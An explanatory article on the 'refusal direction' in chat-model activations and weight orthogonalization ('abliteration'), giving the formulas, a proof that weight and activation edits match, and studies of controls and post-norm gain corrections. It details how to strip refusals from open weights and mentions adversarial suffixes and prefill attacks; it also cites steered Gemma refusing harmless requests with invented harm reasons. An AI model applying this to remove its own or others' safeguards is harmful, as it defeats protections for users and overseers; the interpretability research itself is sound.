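# What removing the refusal direction from a language model's weights shows about weights and activations

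## What is the refusal direction, and what does removing it do?

A chat model is a large language model trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Most chat models also refuse some requests, such as a request to write a blackmail letter. The refusal direction is a direction in the space of such a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes as it processes text. Activations on harmful requests differ on average from those on harmless requests along this direction. Deleting the activations' component along this direction while the model runs suppresses most refusals in many chat models. A small edit to the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, has the same effect and lasts.

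In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described both interventions and tested them on 13 openly downloadable chat models. They call the weight edit weight orthogonalization. It is also known as "abliteration", a blend of "ablate" and "obliterate". A Reddit user called FailSpai coined that word in early 2024, according to legost.in's *abliterate* entry, which uses Wiktionary's data.

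### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may continue with another question, and Arditi and colleagues note that it does not refuse harmful requests. The model learns to refuse in later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on written examples of good replies, which are refusals when the request is harmful. In preference training, it produces several replies, people or another model compare them, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

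Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They class the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as aligned by preference optimisation. As usually practised, these methods train a model to imitate text or reward it for the text it produces, without reference to directions in its activations. Neither method guaranteed that the same simple geometry would appear in all 13 models.

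### The residual stream

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token of the text and passes it up through a stack of layers. That vector is the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues write the work of layer $l$ on token $i$ in two lines:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

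Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the token's vector at the start of the layer. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word or word piece. Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. The important part is the plus signs. A layer never replaces the vector, it only adds to it, so the residual stream at any depth is a running sum of the embedding and the output of every block so far. (The two lines leave out the normalisation steps that real transformers contain.)

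*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; layers pass information to one another by "writing" to it and "reading" from it, both through matrix multiplication. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. The matrices that write to the stream, called the writer matrices, matter most for refusal. They are the embedding matrix and the final weight matrix of each attention block and each MLP. Everything in the stream enters through them, apart from bias terms and, in some models, a table of position vectors.

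The stream's vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The individual entries aren't special. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could rotate the whole space, and the matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. This is one reason researchers look for concepts in directions and don't expect each concept to have its own entry.

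A direction is a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one. The dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $\hat{r}$. Multiplying $\hat{r}$ by that number gives the projection $\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$, the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$. For example, if $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 10)$, the dot product is 11 and the projection is $(6.6, 8.8)$. Subtracting the projection from $x$ leaves $(-1.6, 1.2)$, whose dot product with $\hat{r}$ is zero. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the same subtraction removes the part of $x$ along $\hat{r}$ and leaves the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ unchanged.

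### Estimating the direction

To find a candidate, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over harmful prompts and $\nu$ the mean over harmless ones, at layer $l$ and token position $i$. This estimate is the difference in means. Averaging washes out most of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic and phrasing, and keeps whatever separates the two sets as wholes. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages; dividing by it gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$.

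They took these averages at the template tokens that follow the user's text, which close the user's turn and open the model's. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate vector, and they chose one per model by testing the candidates on separate validation prompts. Ablating the chosen vector had to lower refusal and leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and adding it had to raise refusal.

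The researchers picked the vector for its effects on the validation prompts, so its success on those prompts is weak evidence. The better evidence comes from the test prompts, which overlap with neither of the earlier sets. Arditi and colleagues regard the work as an existence proof, and say that their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best one. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still follows the 2024 method, computing a normalised difference in means.

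### Deleting the direction and adding it

Directional ablation replaces every activation by the same activation minus its projection:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

Arditi and colleagues deleted the component along the refusal direction at every token and every layer, after both the attention block and the MLP. If they had deleted it at only one layer, any later layer could have written it back.

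Unlike ablation, activation addition changes only the layer $r$ came from, where it adds the full difference vector at every token, $x' = x + r$. Because $r$ runs from the harmless mean to the harmful mean, this moves a typical harmless activation close to the typical harmful one. Addition therefore tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, whereas ablation tests whether the model can refuse without it.

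Two scores measure the effect of ablation. The first counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The second uses a separate classifier model, Llama Guard 2, to label each reply safe or unsafe. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, and ablation sharply reduced refusals across the models. For Llama 3 8B, the share of refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share of replies labelled safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15.

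The gap between 0.01 and 0.15 comes from replies that contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B agreed to help and then explained that there is none. The phrase count can also count a compliant reply as a refusal, as when an edited Qwen 72B opened with the standard disclaimer and then complied. A refusal score near zero therefore means that a model has stopped declining requests, not that all its answers are dangerous.

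Adding the vector had the opposite effect on 100 harmless instructions, which the models normally answer. Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, with the explanation that the request was illegal and unethical. These replies are informative because they include invented reasons about harm as well as a refusal.

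Subtracting $r$ at its own layer, instead of ablating it, suppressed refusal just as well on Llama 3 8B, again to 0.01, but did more damage elsewhere. Arditi and colleagues measured the damage by cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on the unmodified model's own replies to harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction. In their explanation, subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, so it moves harmful activations into the harmless region but also pushes harmless ones out of it, to places where the model's activations do not normally go. Ablation removes only each activation's own component along $r$. Harmless activations have some of this component too, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists its loss among the method's drawbacks.

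After removing the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B, Arditi and colleagues asked the edited model to repeat a sentence in which the original model had refused a harmful request. It did so word for word, although it no longer gives that sentence as an answer to the request itself. This suggests that ablation does more than stop the model from producing the words it uses to refuse. The procedure for selecting the direction had also excluded the last layers, where directions lie close to particular output words.

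Some evidence also comes from a model whose activations nobody had edited. An adversarial suffix is a string of near-gibberish, found by an optimiser, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions as written, with one such suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction in the plain and random-suffix runs, but with the adversarial suffix they looked much like those on harmless prompts. The eight attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that normally write most to the direction wrote far less, and their attention had moved from the instruction to the suffix. In this test of one suffix on one small model, an attack that works purely through the prompt suppressed the same component that ablation deletes.

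### What the vector may stand for

The refusal direction is named for the effect of adding or removing it. Arditi and colleagues say that its meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They estimate the direction from a difference in means, which cannot separate harmfulness from refusal because the harmful prompts in their data are also the ones the models refuse.

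In four pairs of base and chat models, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each chat model and looked for it in the corresponding base model. The base models' activations also aligned with this direction on harmful prompts, but not on harmless ones. Base models don't routinely refuse requests, so in them the direction presumably represents something about the request rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues suggest that safety training makes use of this existing representation.

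Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by including harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Their summary post of the same title reports that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template group by whether the model refuses. The 2024 vectors all came from template tokens, which suggests that they mostly represent refusal.

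To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should answer "No". Adding a harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on the post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, and the authors accepted that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by promoting refusal words. The result is also hard to interpret because "No" is both the unmodified answer and the kind of word a refusal direction would promote. The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction is distinct from refusal, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction is. Later work has taken up the separation between the two directions, and *HARC* (2026) bases a training method on coupling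 them.

Ablation results also suggest that much of what a model represents about a request survives after the refusal direction is removed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed a single direction from each of three chat models. The refusal rate on held-out harmful requests fell from 0.575 to zero in an OLMo model and from 1.0 to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 0.900 to 0.475 in a Llama model. In all three, a probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as its input) kept its accuracy of 1.0, and the subspace that the paper associates with moral distinctions kept its five dimensions. The Llama result also shows that a single direction does not always account for all of a model's refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, though they share a large component.

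So far this section has discussed activations, which exist only while a model runs. Training changes the weights, and affects activations only through them. Arditi and colleagues' edit also changes the weights, by subtracting from each writer matrix the part that writes along $\hat{r}$. This is a rank-one edit, meaning that the change to each matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector, and it needs no further training or examples of harmful replies. If training installs refusal by changing the weights, and so small a change to them removes most of it, what does the edit show about how a model's weights and activations are related?

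## Why does editing the weights give the same result as editing the activations?

The residual stream is a sum, and the component of a sum along any direction is the sum of its terms' components. Directional ablation deletes the component along $\hat{r}$ from the total after the terms are added. Weight orthogonalization changes the matrices that produce the terms, so that no term has a component along $\hat{r}$. For a single addition, the two methods therefore give the same result. Showing that they still agree after dozens of layers takes a short proof, because each layer's output depends on what earlier layers wrote to the stream.

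### The formula

For every writer matrix $W$, Arditi and colleagues substitute

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

and they treat any bias vector $b$ that a block adds to its output in the same way, $b' = b - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top b$. Where a model has a table of position vectors, they edit that as well. Some models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer holds many alternative MLPs and sends each token to a few of them. For one of these, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the formula to each expert's matrix separately, with the same $\hat{r}$ throughout.

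Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, with the vector's entries as the weights. Column $j$ of an MLP's last matrix is therefore the direction in which hidden unit $j$ writes to the stream, as *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) explains. The formula subtracts from each column its projection onto $\hat{r}$, just as ablation does to an activation. Every column is then perpendicular to $\hat{r}$, and so is every weighted sum of columns. This is why a single edit made in advance works for new inputs. In the embedding matrix, each column is the starting vector of one vocabulary token, so the edit removes the component along $\hat{r}$ from the starting vectors themselves.

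### The proof

The operation $P$ deletes a vector's component along $\hat{r}$, so $Px = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$ and the edited matrix is $W' = PW$. The proof uses the facts that $P(a+b) = Pa + Pb$ and that $P$ does not change a vector that has no component along $\hat{r}$.

Two copies of a model process the same text. Copy A has the original weights, and a researcher applies $P$ to every token's stream after the embedding and after every block. Copy B has the edited weights and runs without intervention. The claim is that after each application of $P$ in copy A, the two copies have the same streams, with no component along $\hat{r}$.

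Both copies start with the same activation. If a token's original embedding is $e$, the researcher changes it to $Pe$ in copy A, while copy B looks up $Pe$ in its edited embedding matrix.

Suppose the claim holds up to some block, and call the shared stream $x$. The block reads the stream and computes an intermediate vector $t$, which it passes to its writer matrix. The edit has changed nothing inside the block before that matrix, and both copies read the same $x$, so both arrive at the same $t$. (An attention block reads the streams of earlier tokens too, but the claim covers those as well.) Copy A then adds $Wt + b$ to the stream, and the researcher applies $P$:

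$$P(x + Wt + b) = Px + PWt + Pb = x + W't + b'$$

Copy B adds $W't + b'$ to $x$ and gets the same result. Neither $x$ nor the new terms have a component along $\hat{r}$, so their sum has none. The claim therefore holds after this block too, and the same argument applies to every later block. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, receives the same vector in both copies, so both copies give the same probabilities.

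Appendix E of Arditi and colleagues shows that the two edits give the same result for one block, assuming that ablation has already removed the refusal direction from everything before it. Repeating the argument block by block, starting from the embedding, proves that assumption.

The proof only requires the writer matrix to come after all the nonlinear steps, with nothing between it and the addition. It therefore holds even though attention and MLPs are strongly nonlinear, and $t$ can depend on $x$ in any way. A normalisation step at the start of a block doesn't affect the result, because both copies normalise the same vector. The identity can fail in post-norm models, because they normalise after the writer matrix.

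Weight changes and activation changes don't usually match this well. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) compares small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to the activations around it, and derives a correspondence that is only first-order, meaning it ignores errors of the order of the square of the change. The paper also proves that the two kinds of change can have different effects. Changing a block's weights cannot alter $x$, the part of the residual stream carried over from earlier layers, whereas changing the stream after the block acts on both $x$ and the block's output. In orthogonalization this difference disappears only if every earlier part of the model that writes to the stream has had the same edit, because $x$ then has no component along the refusal direction left to delete.

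### A worked example

Take $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ again, and a writer matrix with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The dot products of $\hat{r}$ with the two columns are 3 and 2. Multiplying $\hat{r}$ by each gives the part to subtract:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 1.2 \\ 2.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

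Let the input be $t = (1, 0)$, which picks out the first column of the matrix. The original matrix gives the output $(1, 3)$, whose component along $\hat{r}$ is 3. Subtracting $3\hat{r} = (1.8, 2.4)$ from this output leaves $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The edited matrix gives $(-0.8, 0.6)$ directly.

With only two dimensions, the edit is drastic because every output of $W'$ lies on a single line. A real residual stream has far more dimensions, so removing one leaves most of the space intact.

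Editing one matrix isn't enough to match ablation, because the edit removes only that matrix's own contribution along $\hat{r}$, while ablating the stream removes everything written along $\hat{r}$ up to that point. Using the same numbers, suppose the stream already holds $(4, -3)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. Adding the original output gives $(5, 0)$, which ablation turns into $(3.2, -2.4)$. Adding the edited output to $(4, -3)$ gives the same result. But if an earlier, unedited matrix has left $(5, 10)$ in the stream, with a component of 11 along $\hat{r}$, adding the edited output gives $(4.2, 10.6)$, which still has a component of 11. Ablation after the addition would remove that component along with the new one.

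### What "rank-one" means here

Rearranging the formula shows what the edit subtracts:

$$W - W' = \hat{r}\,(W^\top \hat{r})^\top$$

The right-hand side is a column vector times a row vector, so the edit has rank one. In the example, the column is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the row is $(3, 2)$, and multiplying them gives the four numbers subtracted above. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which builds rank-one edits for other purposes, explains that the output vector (here, the column) sets the direction in which the matrix's output changes. The input vector (the row) determines which inputs trigger the change, through its dot product with the input.

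In orthogonalization, the output vector is always $\hat{r}$, and each matrix has its own input vector, $W^\top \hat{r}$. An input's dot product with $W^\top \hat{r}$ is the amount that the original matrix writes along $\hat{r}$, and the edit removes only that amount. For the input $(2, -3)$, the dot product with $(3, 2)$ is zero, so the original and edited matrices both give $(-4, 3)$.

Activation addition also has an exact counterpart in the weights. Arditi and colleagues note that subtracting the full vector $r$ at one layer is equivalent to subtracting it from the bias of the MLP just below. This edit subtracts the same vector for every input, whereas the amount that orthogonalization removes depends on the input.

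Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and so 65 writer matrices: one embedding matrix, 32 in attention blocks and 32 in MLPs. The edit makes a rank-one change to each. If you set the 65 matrices side by side to form one wide matrix, the combined change is also rank-one, because it is a single column, $\hat{r}$, times one long row. So it's reasonable for Arditi and colleagues to call the whole edit rank-one.

Although the edit to each matrix is rank-one, it normally changes almost every entry slightly, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries. But the edit requires little new information. The input vectors $W^\top \hat{r}$ come from weights already in the model, so the researcher supplies only $\hat{r}$, which is 4,096 numbers for the entire network.

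### Writing a direction and reading it

A different edit would stop matrices from reading $\hat{r}$. The matrices that read the stream include those at the start of each attention block and MLP, and the final one that scores the next token. To make such a matrix $R$ ignore the component along $\hat{r}$, the projection has to go on the other side:

$$R' = R - R\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top$$

This is also a rank-one change, but the changes to the different matrices now share the input vector $\hat{r}$ rather than the output vector, and each has its own output vector $R\hat{r}$. Applying it to the example matrix $W$ gives a matrix that sends $\hat{r}$ to zero but maps $(1, 0)$ to $(-0.32, 1.44)$, which has a component of 0.96 along $\hat{r}$. Conversely, the write-edited $W'$ never produces anything along $\hat{r}$, but it still maps $\hat{r}$ to $(0.16, -0.12)$.

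In a transformer without normalisation, applying the reading edit to every reader would give the same final output as ablation. The component would build up in the stream but would not affect any later computation. But real models normalise the stream before each block reads it, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. A component that no matrix reads still adds to that size, so it scales down everything else. Editing the writers avoids this because the component never enters the stream.

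Orthogonalization does not change the matrices inside the blocks that read from the residual stream. If a later layer responds to $\hat{r}$ by starting a refusal, the weights that produce this response are still in the edited model, but they no longer receive $\hat{r}$ as input.

### What the identity cannot show

The only property of $\hat{r}$ that the proof uses is its unit length. The result therefore also holds for a random direction or a single coordinate axis, even in an untrained network with random weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* calls the two formulations mathematically identical in effect and uses them interchangeably. This is correct for the models it studies, but the equivalence follows from linear algebra and is not evidence about refusal.

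Because ablation and orthogonalization are equivalent, finding that both suppress refusal in a model counts as one result. Arditi and colleagues accept this and treat their scores for ablation as scores for the edited weights. The equivalence is useful in practice because ablating activations requires intervening every time the model runs, whereas an model with edited weights can be passed on to others as it is.

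Researchers edit the weights using a direction $\hat{r}$, computed as a difference in mean activations. The algebra guarantees that the residual stream will then have no component along $\hat{r}$, but the effect on the model's behavior is an empirical finding. The edit might have changed very little, if harmful prompts merely happened to differ along $\hat{r}$ and nothing later in the network used the difference to decide whether to refuse. Or it might have wrecked the model, if ordinary language depended on the same direction.

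The edit nearly eliminated refusals in Llama 3 8B, as the previous section showed, but raised the loss on The Pile, a large collection of mostly non-chat text, only from 2.348 to 2.362. Arditi and colleagues also compared the original and edited models' replies to a random sample of harmless instructions, and many matched word for word. Asked to research a successful small business, both wrote about the eyewear company Warby Parker in nearly the same sentence, although the original ended with its customer numbers and the edited model with its valuation. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on examples of harmful replies. This removed refusals just as well, but raised the loss on the model's own harmless replies about four times as much as the edit did.

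Some of this selectivity comes from how the vector was chosen, since candidates that noticeably changed the output on harmless validation prompts were rejected. This doesn't fully explain it, because a search can only find a selective direction if one exists among the candidates, and the candidates were all plain differences between averages.

### Random directions as a control

Another possible explanation is that refusal is fragile and breaks whenever someone alters every writer matrix at once, whatever the direction. A random-direction control tests this by running the same edit with a random unit vector in place of $\hat{r}$, so that the two edits differ only in the direction removed.

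Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested this control for refusal by editing weights. He counted how often a model both agreed to a harmful request and gave harmful information. In most of the models he tested, removing random directions did not reduce refusal, and removing up to ten left the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B exactly the same. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen 3 1.7B, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 0.22 to 0.45.

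In the 8B and 14B models, removing the difference-in-means direction raised the rate of harmful answers only to 0.07 and 0.06, so it is not very informative that removing random directions had no effect there. The comparison is more useful in Qwen 3 4B, where removing the difference-in-means direction raised the rate from 0.02 to 0.51 and removing random ones did not reduce refusal. In the 1.7B model, the rate reached 0.80, well above the result for random directions, but a good part of that effect seems to come from disturbing a small model, whichever direction is removed.

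The effect of a random edit also depends on which behaviour is measured. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, wrote the opening of a harmful reply for a model, let it continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. They measured how much more often a model said it had meant its own replies than the ones they had started for it. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 27.6 percentage points. Orthogonalizing the weights against the refusal direction reduced it to −0.1. Ten random directions, each used in a separate edit, reduced it to 10.9 on average, so more than half of the drop did not depend on the refusal direction. In Qwen 3 14B, random directions closed the gap as completely as the refusal direction did. Neither kind of edit changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by more than 2.1 points, so this damage was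 not visible in general ability.

A random edit can change a model's words without changing the behaviour being studied, so a null result from a random direction needn't mean that the edit was too weak to do anything. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested this with a behaviour other than refusal, which it calls derailing. It reports that ablating a random direction at all 80 layers changed the text of 42 out of 50 replies in one half of its data and 44 out of 50 in the other. The number of derailed replies fell only from 21 to 19 in one half and didn't change in the other. Ablating the fitted direction cut them to 9 and 5.

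Random directions are nevertheless a weak baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically around 1/64, so a random vector is nearly perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ and to every other direction the model might use. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) also points out that real activations are not spread evenly over the space. A random direction can miss most of the variation in them, in which case ablating it deletes little. The paper prefers comparison directions built from real activations, such as the difference between two of them.

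Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They added a vector for resisting flattery to the activations of Qwen 3 14B and compared its effect with that of three families of 320 other directions. They scaled every direction to shift the model's next-token probabilities on neutral text by about the same amount, as measured by KL divergence. No random direction matched the vector's effect, nor did any direction drawn from the eight dimensions in which the activations varied most. For the third family, they rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of examples, randomly swapping the two members of a pair. Four of these rebuilt vectors did better than the original, which was enough for the original to fail the test. All four pointed in much the same direction as the original, with cosines above 0.80.

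A similarly strict test for refusal would ablate directions that separate prompts by something else, such as topic or tone, and that disturb harmless text as much as $\hat{r}$ does. If refusal survived those edits but not the ablation of $\hat{r}$, fragility would be a much less plausible explanation than it is after a comparison with random vectors alone.

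## When does the weight edit fail to match the activation edit?

The two edits are equivalent only if each writer matrix's output goes directly into the residual stream and the weight edit covers every writer matrix in full. Several recent model families rescale the output before it reaches the stream, and researchers often edit only some of the matrices. In both cases, the weight-edited model can still add a component along $\hat{r}$ to the stream, which directional ablation would remove.

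### Models that rescale a block's output

In the proof by Arditi and colleagues, the writer matrix's output is added directly to the residual stream. But Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 are post-norm models, which normalise and rescale each block's output before adding it. None of them is among the 13 models in the 2024 paper.

Call the writer matrix's output $u$. The model divides $u$ by its root mean square, $\mathrm{rms}(u)$, which is the square root of the average of its squared entries. It then multiplies each entry by a number of its own, taken from a learned list called the gain vector, $\gamma$. The stream receives

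$$y = \frac{\gamma \odot u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. (The term "post-norm" has an older meaning too. The original Transformer of 2017 normalised the sum of the stream and the block's output, after the addition, as *KiteNorm* (2026) sets out.)

Dividing by $\mathrm{rms}(u)$ changes the length of $u$ but not its direction, so it cannot create a component along $\hat{r}$. The gain can, because it stretches some entries more than others and so turns the vector. The component of $y$ along $\hat{r}$ is

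$$\hat{r}^\top y = \frac{(\gamma \odot \hat{r})^\top u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}$$

Orthogonalization makes $\hat{r}^\top u$ zero, but the component along $\hat{r}$ that reaches the stream depends on the dot product of $u$ with $\gamma \odot \hat{r}$, which generally points in a different direction from $\hat{r}$. This component vanishes for every $u$ only if the gain $\gamma$ has the same value in all the entries where $\hat{r}$ is nonzero. Because $\hat{r}$ comes from a difference between two averages, practically all its entries are nonzero, so the gain has to be effectively constant.

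Suppose $\hat{r} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and an edited matrix outputs $u = (1, -1)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$. The root mean square of $u$ is 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged before the gain. With a gain of $(1, 3)$, the stream receives $(1, -3)$. This vector has a component of $-2/\sqrt{2}$, or about $-1.41$, along $\hat{r}$. Ablation would turn $(1, -3)$ into $(2, -2)$, which a constant gain of $(2, 2)$ would have produced without ablation. The component along $\hat{r}$ can also be positive. For $u = (-1, 1)$, it is about $+1.41$.

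Even with a constant gain, the two edits don't match exactly. The weight edit removes the part of $u$ along $\hat{r}$ before the model divides $u$ by its size, so the divisor is smaller than it is with ablation, which acts after the division. The difference is slight if little of $u$ lies along $\hat{r}$. If $u$ has a cosine of 0.1 to $\hat{r}$, the weight edit leaves the rest of $u$ about 0.5% larger than ablation does.

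The size of the leak depends on how unequal the gains are. One measure of this is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.5 in the example. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young read the gains from the released weights and found a median coefficient for attention outputs of 0.65 in Gemma-2-27B and 0.68 in Gemma-4-31B. For MLP outputs, the medians were 0.38 and 0.62. In the two OLMo models, the medians were between 0.09 and 0.34. Gains over 20 times the layer's median appeared in 39 of Gemma 2's 92 gain vectors and 27 of Gemma 4's 120, but in only 4 of the 256 in the two OLMo models. The example's 0.5 is therefore within the range of Gemma's medians, and by the algebra, the leak should be smaller in OLMo.

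### Correcting for the gain

To test whether the leak affects refusal, Young adjusted one version of the single-direction weight edit to account for the gain. The adjusted edit is meant to remove the component along $\hat{r}$ from what reaches the stream, instead of from $u$. An automatic classifier then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to choose the edits. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused and how far the adjustment lowered it.

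| Model | Unedited | Standard edit | Further drop with the correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 45.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 40.4 | 19.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 65.0 | 7.5 |

Refusal fell in all four models, as expected if the leak had been preserving some refusals. The largest drop is hard to interpret, though. The correction lowered Gemma-4-31B's mean capability by 21.4 points across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by 53.0 points. OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on average. In both models, the corrected edit also changed the probabilities of harmless replies more than the standard edit had. Some of the drop in refusal may therefore come from heavier editing rather than from closing the leak. Young raises this problem only for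 those two models, so the drops of 4.2 and 7.5 points in the other two are clearer evidence of the leak's effect.

Those drops are small compared with the variation between runs. Young chose each edit with a partly random automated search, run once per model. When Young repeated ten other searches with a different random seed, on two smaller models, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Three of the four drops are below that median. All four are in the direction that a leak predicts. If the correction made no difference and each result were independently as likely to rise as to fall, that would happen one time in sixteen.

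Nobody has measured the leak in these models. Young checked that the corrected matrices satisfy the intended equation, but did not record the component along $\hat{r}$ while the models ran. The experiment is decent evidence that allowing for the gain lowers refusal, but it doesn't show how much of $\hat{r}$ was reaching the stream before the correction.

The leak also leaves a lot unexplained. With the correction, Olmo-3.1-32B still refused more than half of the harmful prompts, so most of its resistance to this edit must have another cause. The drops in refusal also do not closely match how unequal the gains are. Gemma-2-27B has much more unequal gains than Olmo-3.1-32B, but its refusals fell by less. A plain, uncorrected difference-in-means edit failed completely on Gemma-4-31B, leaving refusal at 90.1%. The same kind of edit lowered refusal in Gemma-2-27B from 88.3% to 73.8%, although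 that model's gains have even more frequent outliers. One proposed explanation for similar failures in Gemma 3 is that a single very large entry of the stream dominates the difference in means, so the edit removes the wrong direction. Young did not test this on Gemma 4.

### Edits that leave something out

The proof also requires a complete edit, but the edits in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* leave the embedding unchanged, and their strength varies by layer, falling to zero in some. Each of these choices breaks the equivalence, even in a model with no gain after the writer matrices.

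Leaving out the embedding probably matters least. If every attention and MLP writer has had the full edit, nothing after the embedding can write along $\hat{r}$, so each token keeps its initial component along $\hat{r}$ through every layer. That component depends on the token and not on the text around it. At the template tokens after the user's request, where Arditi and colleagues estimated the direction, it is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so the model can't use it there to decide whether to refuse. Within the request, it still varies from token to token, and attention blocks can read it.

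Leaving whole layers unedited matters more, because those layers still write along $\hat{r}$ in response to the prompt. Suppose three blocks write 2, 3 and 4 along $\hat{r}$, and assume for simplicity that changing one block's output doesn't affect the others. Editing only the second block's matrix removes the 3 and leaves a total of 6. Ablating the stream only after the second block removes both the 2 and the 3, which leaves 4.

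The two edits differ further at partial strength. At strength $\lambda$ the weight edit becomes $W' = W - \lambda\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$, so the matrix still writes a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of its original amount along $\hat{r}$. If ten blocks each write 1 along $\hat{r}$, again without reacting to one another, editing the weights at strength one half leaves a total of 5. Halving the stream's component after every block leaves just under 1, because each later step halves the early contributions again. At full strength both methods leave nothing, so the difference is easy to miss.

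If a model still refuses 40% of harmful prompts after an incomplete edit, the refusals may depend on other directions or on the part of $\hat{r}$ that the edit left in place. Only a complete edit, or ablating $\hat{r}$ from the activations at every layer, can rule out the second explanation.

### Is zero the right target?

So far the standard of success has been a stream with no component along $\hat{r}$. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, question that standard. Setting the component to zero assumes that zero means "no refusal". Activations often lie far from the origin, however, and those on harmless prompts can have a sizeable component along $\hat{r}$ of their own. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe refusal as an affine function of the activation, that is, a linear function plus a constant. On this account, the edit should move the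 component to its average on harmless prompts:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x + \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top \nu$$

Here $\nu$ is the harmless mean, as before. The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and the third adds back the component along the refusal direction that a typical harmless activation has.

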